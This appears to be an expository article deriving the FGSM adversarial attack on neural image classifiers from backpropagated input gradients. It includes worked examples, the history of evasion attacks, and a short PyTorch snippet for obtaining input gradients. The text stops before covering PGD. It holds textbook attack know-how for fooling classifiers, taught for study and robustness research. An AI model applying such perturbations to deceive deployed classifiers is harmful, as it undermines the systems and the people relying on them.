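# How the FGSM and PGD adversarial attacks are derived from backpropagated input gradients

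## Neural network classifiers and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "pig". An attacker can usually make the label wrong by changing the photograph so slightly that a human would not notice. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two standard ways to find such a change. Both use the gradient of the network's loss with respect to its input. FGSM takes the best single step on a linearised loss, while PGD takes several smaller steps and projects back to the allowed inputs after each one.

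### What the network computes

A neural network takes a grey image as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, define a classifier as a function that maps such a list to one of $k$ labels. A deep network builds this function by chaining simpler functions called layers.

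A layer multiplies the values coming in by a table of weights $W$ and adds a list of biases $b$. The results are the layer's pre-activations, $z$. It then applies a fixed non-linear function to each pre-activation separately. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. With $h^{(0)} = x$, layer $l$ computes

$$z^{(l)} = W^{(l)} h^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}, \qquad h^{(l)} = \max(0, z^{(l)}).$$

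The last layer has no ReLU. Its pre-activations, one per class, are the logits $s_1, \dots, s_k$, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit. The symbol $\theta$ denotes all the weights and biases.

A network with two pixels, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand:

$$W^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&-3\end{pmatrix},\quad b^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad b^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

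The image $x = (0.6, 0.4)$ has true class A. Its hidden pre-activations are $2(0.6) + 0.4 - 1 = 0.6$ and $0.6 - 3(0.4) + 0.5 = -0.1$. The ReLU keeps the first and sets the second to zero, so the hidden layer's output is $(0.6, 0)$. The logits are $0.6$ for A and $-0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2$ for B, so the network correctly classifies the image as A, with a margin of 0.4.

As long as the first unit stays on and the second stays off, the logits are a linear function of the two pixels. That function changes only where a unit switches on or off. ReLU networks of any size are also piecewise linear in their input, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes.

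### Loss and gradient

Training needs a score for how wrong an answer is, and the raw logits do not supply one. The softmax function first turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i}}.$$

The cross-entropy loss is then the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the true class $y$:

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\ln p_y.$$

The loss is near zero when the network gives the right class a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. In the two-pixel example, class A gets probability 0.599, so the loss is 0.513.

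Each entry of a gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Increasing the brightness of the example's first pixel from 0.60 to 0.61 lowers the loss from 0.513 to 0.497, a rate of about −1.6 per unit of brightness. The same increase in the second pixel gives a rate of about −0.8. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input (the input gradient) is therefore close to $(-1.6, -0.8)$. Both entries are negative, so darkening either pixel raises the loss, and darkening the first raises it twice as fast.

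Nudging each pixel in turn helps explain what a gradient is, but it is an inefficient way to compute one because it requires an extra run of the network for every pixel.

### How small is small

Mądry and colleagues' lecture notes show a photograph of a pig with faint noise added. The picture still looks like the same pig, but a neural network labels it an airliner. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is an input $x' = x + r$ that lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of an ordinary input $x$ but gets a different label from the classifier. The difference $r$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

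Everything then hangs on how one measures distance. The tool is a norm, a function that gives a list of numbers a single size. Three matter here:

$$\|r\|_\infty = \max_i |r_i|, \qquad \|r\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}, \qquad \|r\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |r_i|.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm is the total amount of change. They can disagree about which of two perturbations is the smaller, as a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels shows:

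| Change to the image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel moves by 8 of 255 grey levels | 0.031 | 0.88 | 24.6 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the first change but not the second. A pixel at level 100 can move anywhere from 92 to 108, and every pixel can change by the full eight levels at once. The denominator comes from how computers store images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that digital images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. They argue that a classifier has no good reason to respond to a change smaller than that.

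An ℓ∞ budget allows any input in the ℓ∞ ball, which is a box centred at $x$. For the two-pixel image and a budget of 0.1, the box is a square in which the first pixel ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.3 to 0.5. Attacks on images usually also require every pixel to stay between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

The perturbation's appearance depends on the norm. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, reports that attacks under an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget alter all the pixels a little, which looks like a slight blur. An ℓ1 budget leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like scattered salt and pepper. No norm accurately measures what people notice. Mądry and colleagues mention small rotations and shifts of the whole image as natural changes that norm budgets fail to capture. Norms are still used despite this, and the ℓ∞ norm in particular makes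 the mathematics of the attack very simple.

### What the attacker wants and knows

In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the label in advance. With two classes there is no difference, but with a thousand there is a large one. Wiyatno and colleagues give the case of ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs that includes both Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes. An untargeted attack may do no more than swap one sled dog for the other, which is easy and fairly harmless. Turning a dog into an aeroplane takes a targeted attack. (Older security papers use "targeted" differently, for an attack on one particular user or sample, and Biggio and Roli prefer "error-specific" for this reason.)

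Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. For attacks that use gradients, the relevant knowledge is the architecture and the weights, because anyone who has both can compute how the loss responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. NIST calls the white-box assumptions very strong and says they are made mainly to test a system against the worst case. Keeping the weights secret protects a system less than it seems to, because an attacker without them can train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target.

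FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks in their basic form.

### The attacker's problem

Training and attacking use the same loss function and pull it in opposite directions. Mądry and colleagues set the two problems next to each other. Training holds the data fixed, $N$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, and looks for weights that make the average loss small:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

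The attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation of one input that makes its loss large:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x + r, y).$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises $L(\theta, x + r, t)$, where $t$ is the desired label. Training can change the weights in any way that lowers the loss, but the attacker must keep the perturbation $r$ within the budget. From this comparison, Mądry and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples should not be very surprising, because ordinary training aims for a low average loss on data from some distribution and does not account for an adversary.

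The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as a proxy for it. Wiyatno and colleagues note that raising the loss by a given amount with FGSM does not guarantee a misclassification. If the loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the true class has more than half the probability, so the label is right. If the loss is above $\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of classes, the true class has a probability below $1/k$, so some other class has more and the label is wrong. Between these two values, the label can be right or wrong. With two classes, both thresholds equal $\ln 2$, so the attacker in the running example has to raise the loss from 0.513 to above 0.693 without leaving the square.

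### The first gradient attacks

People were deliberately fooling classifiers well before deep learning took off. Biggio and Roli trace the research back to 2004 and to spam filters. Most of these filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added the weights up. A spammer could disguise the words with the heaviest weights and leave the rest of the message readable. For some years, some researchers thought that non-linear classifiers might be safer. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector, and suggested that the detector's complicated transformation of the features was too hard to invert.

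Biggio and Roli recall reading this and asking what would happen if someone designed the attack for a non-linear classifier from the start. Such an attack requires no inversion, because the gradient of the classifier's output gives the direction in which that output changes fastest.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), presented at a conference in 2013 and posted online later, describes an attack that starts from a malicious sample and steps repeatedly down the gradient of the classifier's "malicious" score. If a step takes the sample farther from the original than the budget allows, the attack moves it back to the edge of the allowed region. In one demonstration, a linear classifier took an altered handwritten 3 for a 7, though it hardly resembled one. The ℓ1 budget was 5,000 grey levels across the image's 784 pixels, enough to flip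 about 20 pixels from black to white or to shift all 784 by about six levels.

Biggio and colleagues mainly tested their attack on PDF malware, where the features were keyword counts and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Linear classifiers almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who did not know the classifier and trained a substitute on only 100 files did nearly as well. Neural networks seemed to hold up much better, but this was because their output was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the descent stalled. When the researchers added a term that drew the sample toward regions full of legitimate files, the attack could make progress again.

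The other discovery came in the same year from work with a different aim, which was to understand what image classifiers had learned. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible changes to the background or to the shape of the object. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, and they called the altered images "adversarial examples". Many of these images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different architecture or different training data.

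Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem the other way round from Biggio's group, with a target label $t$ and no fixed budget. They minimised

$$c\,\|r\|_2 + L(\theta, x + r, t)$$

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ sets the price of distortion: a large $c$ favours a small change, and a small $c$ favours reaching the target. For the minimisation they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from a series of its gradients. Since no one knows the right $c$ beforehand, they had to search over its values and solve the problem afresh for each.

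Biggio and Roli think the search for the smallest change is better suited to studying a network's sensitivity than its security. An attacker who can make a larger change has no reason to stop just across the decision boundary, where a slight shift of the threshold would undo the attack. Fixing the maximum size of the change and searching for the worst input within that limit addresses this concern, but does not by itself make the search easier. An ℓ∞ ball around a 28-by-28 image has $2^{784}$ corners, too many to try, and the worst input need not be at a corner. The L-BFGS method works, but it runs a full optimisation for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues report that this much computation made it impractical to train networks on adversarial examples, which would have to be regenerated as the weights changed.

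## How backpropagation computes the gradient at the input

Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) describes it as a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the network's output and the desired output. Each adjustment needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which backpropagation computes by applying the chain rule from the output back towards the input. An attacker instead needs the derivative with respect to every pixel, and can compute it by continuing the same backward pass one step further than training requires, through the first layer to the input.

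### The error signal

The sweep, or backward pass, carries one list of numbers from layer to layer. This list is the error signal $\delta^{(l)}$, which holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each pre-activation of layer $l$:

$$\delta_i^{(l)} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i^{(l)}}.$$

At the last layer, $K$, the pre-activations are the logits. Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

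$$L = -\ln p_y = -s_y + \ln \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s_i}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $s_j$ is $e^{s_j} / \sum_i e^{s_i}$, which is just $p_j$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the true class and nothing for the others. The error signal at the output is therefore the softmax probabilities minus the label,

$$\delta^{(K)} = p - e_y,$$

where $e_y$ is a list with a 1 in the true class's place and zeros elsewhere.

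To go back a layer, note that a pre-activation $z_j^{(l)}$ affects the loss only through the pre-activations of the next layer, which are

$$z_i^{(l+1)} = \sum_j W_{ij}^{(l+1)} \varphi\big(z_j^{(l)}\big) + b_i^{(l+1)}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the layer's non-linear function, such as the ReLU. A small change in $z_j^{(l)}$ changes $z_i^{(l+1)}$ at the rate $W_{ij}^{(l+1)} \varphi'(z_j^{(l)})$, and each unit $i$ passes its change on to the loss at the rate $\delta_i^{(l+1)}$. The chain rule multiplies the two rates along each route and adds up the routes:

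$$\delta_j^{(l)} = \sum_i \delta_i^{(l+1)} W_{ij}^{(l+1)} \varphi'\big(z_j^{(l)}\big).$$

In matrix form, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, this is

$$\delta^{(l)} = \Big( \big(W^{(l+1)}\big)^{\top} \delta^{(l+1)} \Big) \odot \varphi'\big(z^{(l)}\big).$$

For a ReLU, $\varphi'$ is 1 if the unit was on in the forward pass and 0 if it was off, so multiplying by the last factor sets the entries of the units that were off to zero.

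Because the backward pass uses the transposed matrix, the weight $W_{ij}$ that carries unit $j$'s value forward to unit $i$ also carries unit $i$'s error back to unit $j$. Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, explains that neuroscientists find this implausible as an account of the brain, where the forward and backward connections are physically separate and no known mechanism keeps them equal. Feedback alignment, a training rule, avoids the problem by sending errors back through fixed random matrices. On a computer, anyone who has the weights for the forward pass also has them for the backward pass.

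### Two gradients from one error signal

The recursion stops, in training, at the first hidden layer. Its pre-activations are $z^{(1)} = W^{(1)} x + b^{(1)}$, so each $z_i^{(1)}$ contains the products $W_{ij}^{(1)} x_j$. The derivative of such a product with respect to the weight is the pixel, and its derivative with respect to the pixel is the weight. This gives two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^{(1)}} = \delta^{(1)} x^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_x L = \big(W^{(1)}\big)^{\top} \delta^{(1)}.$$

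The derivative for a pixel is a sum over all the units in the first layer, because the pixel feeds every one of them, whereas a first-layer weight feeds only one unit and its derivative is a single product. The formula for the input gradient is the recursion applied once more without the factor $\varphi'$, because pixels do not pass through a non-linear function before they reach the first layer.

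Training updates the weights but not the image, so it doesn't need the second product and normally skips it. Nøkland (2015), in *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, points out that the input gradient is still easily available by backpropagating one more step, from the first hidden layer to the input. Training the first layer by backpropagation already requires computing $\delta^{(1)}$, so one more matrix product gives the gradient that FGSM and PGD use.

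We can check this method on the two-pixel network with classes A and B, where nudging the pixels gave a gradient of about $(-1.6, -0.8)$. The network's probability for the true class A was 0.599, so the output error signal is $(-0.401, 0.401)$. Multiplying by the transposed output weights gives $(-0.803, -1.204)$. The second hidden unit was off, so its entry becomes zero and $\delta^{(1)} = (-0.803, 0)$. Multiplying by the transposed first-layer weights then gives $(-1.605, -0.803)$, which matches the estimate from nudging the pixels.

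### The example network

A network with a single output score makes the arithmetic shorter, and the worked attacks below all use it. The labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and the network predicts $+1$ when its score $z$ is positive. The loss is the logistic loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues also use when they analyse a linear classifier:

$$L = \ln\big(1 + e^{-yz}\big).$$

This loss is another form of the two-class cross-entropy. With two logits, $-\ln p_A$ equals $\ln(1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)})$, which depends only on the difference between the logits, and $z$ replaces that difference.

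The network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and these weights:

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b^{(2)} = 0.$$

The input is $x = (1, 1)$ and its true label is $+1$.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden pre-activations | $1 + 0.5$ and $-2 + 1 + 0.9$ | $(1.5, -0.1)$ |
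| Hidden outputs | ReLU of each | $(1.5, 0)$ |
| Score | $1(1.5) - 2(0)$ | $z = 1.5$ |
| Loss | $\ln(1 + e^{-1.5})$ | $0.201$ |
| Output error signal | $-1/(1 + e^{1.5})$ | $-0.182$ |
| Hidden error signal | $(1, -2)(-0.182)$, second entry deleted | $\delta^{(1)} = (-0.182, 0)$ |
| Input gradient | $1(-0.182) - 2(0)$ and $0.5(-0.182) + 1(0)$ | $(-0.182, -0.091)$ |

The output error signal is again a probability minus a label. The network assigns class $+1$ a probability of 0.818, so the signal is $0.818 - 1 = -0.182$.

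As in the network with classes A and B, lowering either input raises the loss, and lowering the first raises it twice as fast as lowering the second. The weight gradient $\delta^{(1)} x^{\top}$ uses the same error signal. Its first row is $(-0.182, -0.182)$ and its second row is zero, so a training step would increase both weights of the first hidden unit and leave the second unit's weights unchanged.

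The second unit also contributes nothing to the input gradient, although its pre-activation is only 0.1 below the activation threshold.

### What the gradient costs

Nudging each variable in turn is a simple form of the method of finite differences. For a function of $n$ variables, it takes $n + 1$ evaluations, one at the starting point and one for each nudge (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026, *How to Look Inside the Black Box*). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values, so computing its gradient this way takes 150,529 forward passes, whereas backpropagation takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

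Backpropagating the error signal to the input takes about as much computation as the forward pass. A layer with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs needs $mn$ multiplications going forward, another $mn$ to send the error signal back through the transposed weights, and another $mn$ to compute the weight gradient. A training step therefore takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, while computing the input gradient for an attack takes roughly as much as two, because it doesn't need the weight gradients. Nøkland ran an extra forward and backward pass before every training step to perturb the training images, and found that this added about 70% to the computing time, close to the 67% expected from adding two passes to three.

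The saving comes from the order of the multiplications. Written out in full, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \big(W^{(1)}\big)^{\top} D^{(1)} \big(W^{(2)}\big)^{\top} D^{(2)} \cdots \big(W^{(K)}\big)^{\top} \delta^{(K)},$$

where $D^{(l)}$ is a diagonal matrix that holds the values $\varphi'(z^{(l)})$. Multiplying from the right starts with a single list of numbers and never produces anything larger than another list. Multiplying from the left means carrying a whole matrix through the network, with one row per pixel. Computer scientists call the two orders the reverse mode and the forward mode of automatic differentiation. According to *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018), the forward mode is $d$ times as expensive for the gradient of a function with $d$ inputs.

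Reverse mode applies to any program built from elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, not only to neural networks. Gasnikov and colleagues state the general result, which Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky proved in 1984. If a program computes a single number in $T$ elementary operations, reverse mode computes that number and its gradient in at most $C \cdot T$ operations. The constant $C$ depends on which elementary operations the program may use, but not on the function or the number of inputs. The bound holds because each operation has only a few arguments, and the reverse sweep handles each link between an operation and an argument once, in a fixed number of operations.

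Sources give different constants because they count different operations. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gives exactly 3 for programs made of polynomial operations when only multiplications count, because the product $uv$ takes one multiplication going forward and two coming back, one for each factor. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives a constant of 5 in its statement of the theorem that Walter Baur and Volker Strassen published in 1983. That version also counts additions, and the difference comes from adding the two backward products to their running totals. In an attack, one factor of nearly every product is a fixed weight whose derivative isn't needed, so the constant falls to about 2.

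The bound applies only to functions with a single output. Griewank stresses that the computation needed to get the derivatives of many outputs generally grows in proportion to their number. Computing the input gradients of all 1,000 logits of an ImageNet classifier would take about 1,000 backward passes. The trainer and the attacker both avoid this by differentiating the loss, which is a single number.

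The main drawback of reverse mode is its memory use, since the backward pass needs values from the forward pass in reverse order. Gasnikov and colleagues call this the bottleneck in training large networks. The usual remedy, checkpointing, stores only some of the values and recomputes the rest. An attack on a ReLU network needs less memory than training because it doesn't compute the weight gradients, which require each layer's outputs. To propagate the error signals back to the input, it only has to store which units were active.

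### What "exact" means

Finite differences also introduce an error that backpropagation avoids. For the first pixel of the network with classes A and B, a nudge of 0.01 gives a slope of −1.586, while the true slope is −1.605. A smaller nudge brings the estimate closer, until rounding becomes a problem. With a nudge of one millionth, the two losses differ by so little that rounding them to 32-bit numbers can distort the slope by almost 4%. Backpropagation uses no nudge and instead multiplies and adds the exact derivatives of the individual operations. The result is the true derivative of the function the network computes, apart from rounding and a convention about the ReLU's derivative at zero.

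However, the gradient is the exact slope of the loss only at the input where it is computed, and the slope can differ at other inputs. In the example network, lowering the first input by 0.05 brings the second hidden unit to its threshold. Just past that threshold, the slope of the loss with respect to the first input jumps from about −0.19 to about −0.95.

The convention applies when a pre-activation is exactly zero, where the ReLU has slope 0 on one side, slope 1 on the other, and no derivative. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, report that the widely used libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all set the derivative there to 0, although any value between 0 and 1 would be mathematically defensible. They cite a theorem suggesting that the choice hardly matters, because backpropagation with any of these values returns the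 true gradient for all settings of the weights except a set of zero volume.

Computers do not use real numbers, though, and *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (2023) notes that the set of numbers a machine can represent also has zero volume. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the same starting weights and the same batches of images. One copy used 0 for the slope at the kink and the other used 1. The copies stayed identical until iteration 65, when a pre-activation was exactly zero and they diverged. The team also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for another network and ran all of MNIST through each. The choice of slope changed the gradient somewhere in the data for every set of weights at 16-bit precision, for 40% of them at 32-bit, and for none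 at 64-bit. Even so, it affected only a small share of the batches, so a single image will seldom land on a kink at the precision most people use.

When the input to a ReLU is exactly 0, where the ReLU has a kink, the computed gradient can be wrong even if the network as a whole has a derivative there. For example, a network that computes $\max(0, t) - \max(0, -t)$ from a single pixel $t$ always outputs $t$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But at $t = 0$, a black pixel, both ReLUs are at their kinks, and a library that sets the derivative of each to 0 there returns a slope of 0.

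### Convolutional layers and the code

Image classifiers usually connect each unit to only some of the pixels. A convolutional layer slides a small table of weights, the filter, across the image and computes one pre-activation at each position. This is still multiplication by a matrix, with the filter's weights in every row and zeros in most other entries, so the same recursion applies. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives an example in which the matrix turns 16 pixels into 4 pre-activations. The transpose of that matrix turns the 4 error signals into 16 derivatives, one for each pixel.

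Software usually does not build the matrix, because multiplying by its transpose is equivalent to another convolution. For a row of four pixels and a filter $(a, b)$, the pre-activations are $ax_1 + bx_2$, $ax_2 + bx_3$ and $ax_3 + bx_4$. The second pixel appears in the first two, with weight $b$ and then $a$, so its derivative is $b\delta_1 + a\delta_2$. The third pixel's is $b\delta_2 + a\delta_3$. Sliding the reversed filter $(b, a)$ along the error signals, with a zero added at each end for the outer pixels, gives the same values. In two dimensions, the reversal becomes a 180-degree rotation. *EcoFlow* (2022), a paper on hardware for these calculations, describes how the error signals also need zeros between them if the forward filter moves two pixels at a time.

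Many image networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explain in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the backward pass sends the error signal to the unit that had the largest value and sends zero to the others in the patch.

Nobody has to program these rules by hand. In PyTorch, five lines produce the input gradient of a classifier that returns logits:

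```python
model.eval()
x.requires_grad_(True)
loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y)
loss.backward()
g = x.grad
```

The first line puts the network in test mode. If the network uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, this keeps every unit on so that the gradient is computed for the full network. The second line marks the image as a variable to differentiate with respect to. Weights are marked this way by default but images are not, so the library skips the last matrix product in ordinary training. The fourth line runs the backward pass, and the fifth reads the gradient, which has the same shape as the image.

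The PyTorch tutorial *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018) uses almost the same lines, but its network takes normalised pixels, computed by subtracting 0.1307 from each brightness and dividing by 0.3081. The gradient it obtains is with respect to these normalised values. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to actual brightness is $1/0.3081$, or about 3.2, times as large. The signs are the same, but comparing the sizes of input gradients across networks requires using the same units for all of them.

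### Earlier uses of the input gradient

Several people in different fields came up with the reverse mode in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Griewank, Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish computer science student, had the idea in 1970, about five years after a chemical engineering researcher had discovered and used it. Linnainmaa was working on a question much like the attacker's. He wanted to know how much small rounding errors inside a calculation could change its final result, so he needed the derivative of the result with respect to every intermediate value.

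*Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error* (Williams, 1986) applied backpropagation to a network's input in the same year that Ronald Williams published his backpropagation paper with Rumelhart and Hinton. Williams started from the observation that a network links an input, a set of weights and an output, and that one can look for any of these given the other two. The forward pass finds the output, and training finds the weights. To find an input, Williams kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent on the input to reduce the squared output error.

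The test used a toy network that read three letters at a time and returned a speech sound. Williams trained it on seven words, including "can", "war" and "won", then used it in reverse to get a spelling from a sound. Every letter unit started at about 0.1, and about 50 gradient steps adjusted these values until the network produced the desired sound. Some vowels were ambiguous until the next consonant came, but the procedure then settled on the right vowel in every trial that presented the sounds one after another.

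Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the method for continuous networks and recommended it as a tool for examining them. They noted that the input it finds is not unique and depends on the starting point. This dependence is useful to an attacker, who starts at a real photograph and wants to end up close to it, but it was a drawback for anyone who wanted a typical input for a given output. By 1995 the manual for SNNS, a neural network simulator, included the technique. Its page on inversion, *The Algorithm* (1995), describes the error signals that reach the input layer as a gradient in input space, computed as in training but without changing the weights.

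Some of this work came very close to adversarial examples. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, discuss an older variant that penalises distance from a given input, an objective very similar to the one Szegedy and colleagues minimised in 2013. Lu and colleagues considered the variant unsound because, with a strong penalty, the search never quite reaches the requested output. An attacker doesn't need to reach it, because any output on the wrong side of the decision boundary is enough. Linden (1992), in a Usenet post titled *Re: Network Inversion*, recalled that the 1989 paper had already pointed out that inversion easily generates counterexamples very near the class boundaries. A person could label these correctly and add them to the training set, which would move the boundary. The aim was to improve classification,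 and Linden does not mention security.

In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues used the input gradient to show which parts of a photograph a classifier responds to. They differentiated the logit of one class instead of the loss, which changes only the start of the backward pass. The output error signal becomes $e_c$, which has a 1 for the chosen class and zeros for the rest. For the two-pixel network, the input gradient is $(2, 1)$ for the logit of A and $(-2, -1)$ for the logit of B. Multiplying these by $-0.401$ and $0.401$, the entries of softmax minus label, and adding the results gives the input gradient of the loss again.

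A saliency map is an image showing the size of each pixel's derivative. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of the three values at each pixel. They computed each map with one backward pass through a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the bright areas tended to lie on the object. They then used the maps to draw boxes around objects, although the network had learned only from labels, without locations. In that year's ImageNet localisation contest, the method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the task. The input gradient of an ordinary classifier therefore contains information about where the object is. Simonyan and colleagues also interpreted the map as showing which pixels need to change the least to affect the class score the most.

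## FGSM as the best single step on a linearised loss

Backpropagation gives the slope of the loss for every pixel. The attacker wants the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss the most, but finding it exactly is hard. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, point out that the problem is generally non-convex, and non-trivial even for linear regression. FGSM simplifies the problem by replacing the loss with a linear function that has the same value and slopes at the original image. It then finds the perturbation within the budget that raises this function the most.

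### Deriving the step

Near the original image $x$, the loss is close to its first-order Taylor expansion:

$$L(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + g^{\top}\eta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

Here $g$ is the input gradient and $\eta$, the usual letter in work on FGSM, is the perturbation ($r$ in the attacker's problem). Since $L(\theta, x, y)$ does not depend on $\eta$, the attacker only has to make $g^{\top}\eta$ as large as possible:

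$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \eta_i.$$

An ℓ∞ budget lets each $\eta_i$ range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$, whatever the other pixels do, so the attacker can choose the values one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\epsilon$. If it is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Either way the pixel contributes $\epsilon |g_i|$, which gives

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad g^{\top}\eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |g_i| = \epsilon \|g\|_1.$$

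Adding this perturbation to the image is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

When a pixel's derivative is zero, moving the pixel doesn't change the linear function, and the convention $\mathrm{sign}(0) = 0$ leaves it where it is. If a step would take a pixel below 0 or above 1, the attacker clips it to that range. The clipped perturbation is still the best one for the linear function, because each pixel with a nonzero derivative moves as far as the limits allow in the direction that increases the function.

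The sign function discards the sizes of the derivatives because the ℓ∞ constraint limits each pixel's change separately. If one pixel's derivative is a thousandth of its neighbour's, moving that pixel by the full $\epsilon$ adds very little to the loss, but it doesn't reduce how far the neighbour can move, so FGSM moves both by the same amount. The sizes do affect the predicted gain, $\epsilon \|g\|_1$. Doubling every derivative doubles this gain but leaves the perturbation unchanged.

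### Budgets in other norms

Under an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget, moving one pixel leaves less for the others, so the sizes of the derivatives affect the step as well. The largest first-order gain under any norm is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient:

$$\max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon} g^{\top}\eta = \epsilon \|g\|_*, \qquad \|g\|_* = \max_{\|u\| \le 1} g^{\top}u.$$

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state this as a lemma and note that the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Lyu and colleagues derive the step itself:

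$$\eta_i = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i) \left( \frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q} \right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to 0, the bracket becomes 1 and only the sign remains. At $p = 2$ the exponent is 1, so each pixel moves in proportion to its derivative. As $p$ falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit, so every ratio below 1 shrinks to zero and only the pixel with the largest derivative moves.

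| Budget | Best step | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$ |
| ℓ2 | $\epsilon \, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$ |
| ℓ1 | $\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_j)$ at the pixel $j$ with the largest derivative in size, 0 elsewhere | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_\infty$ |

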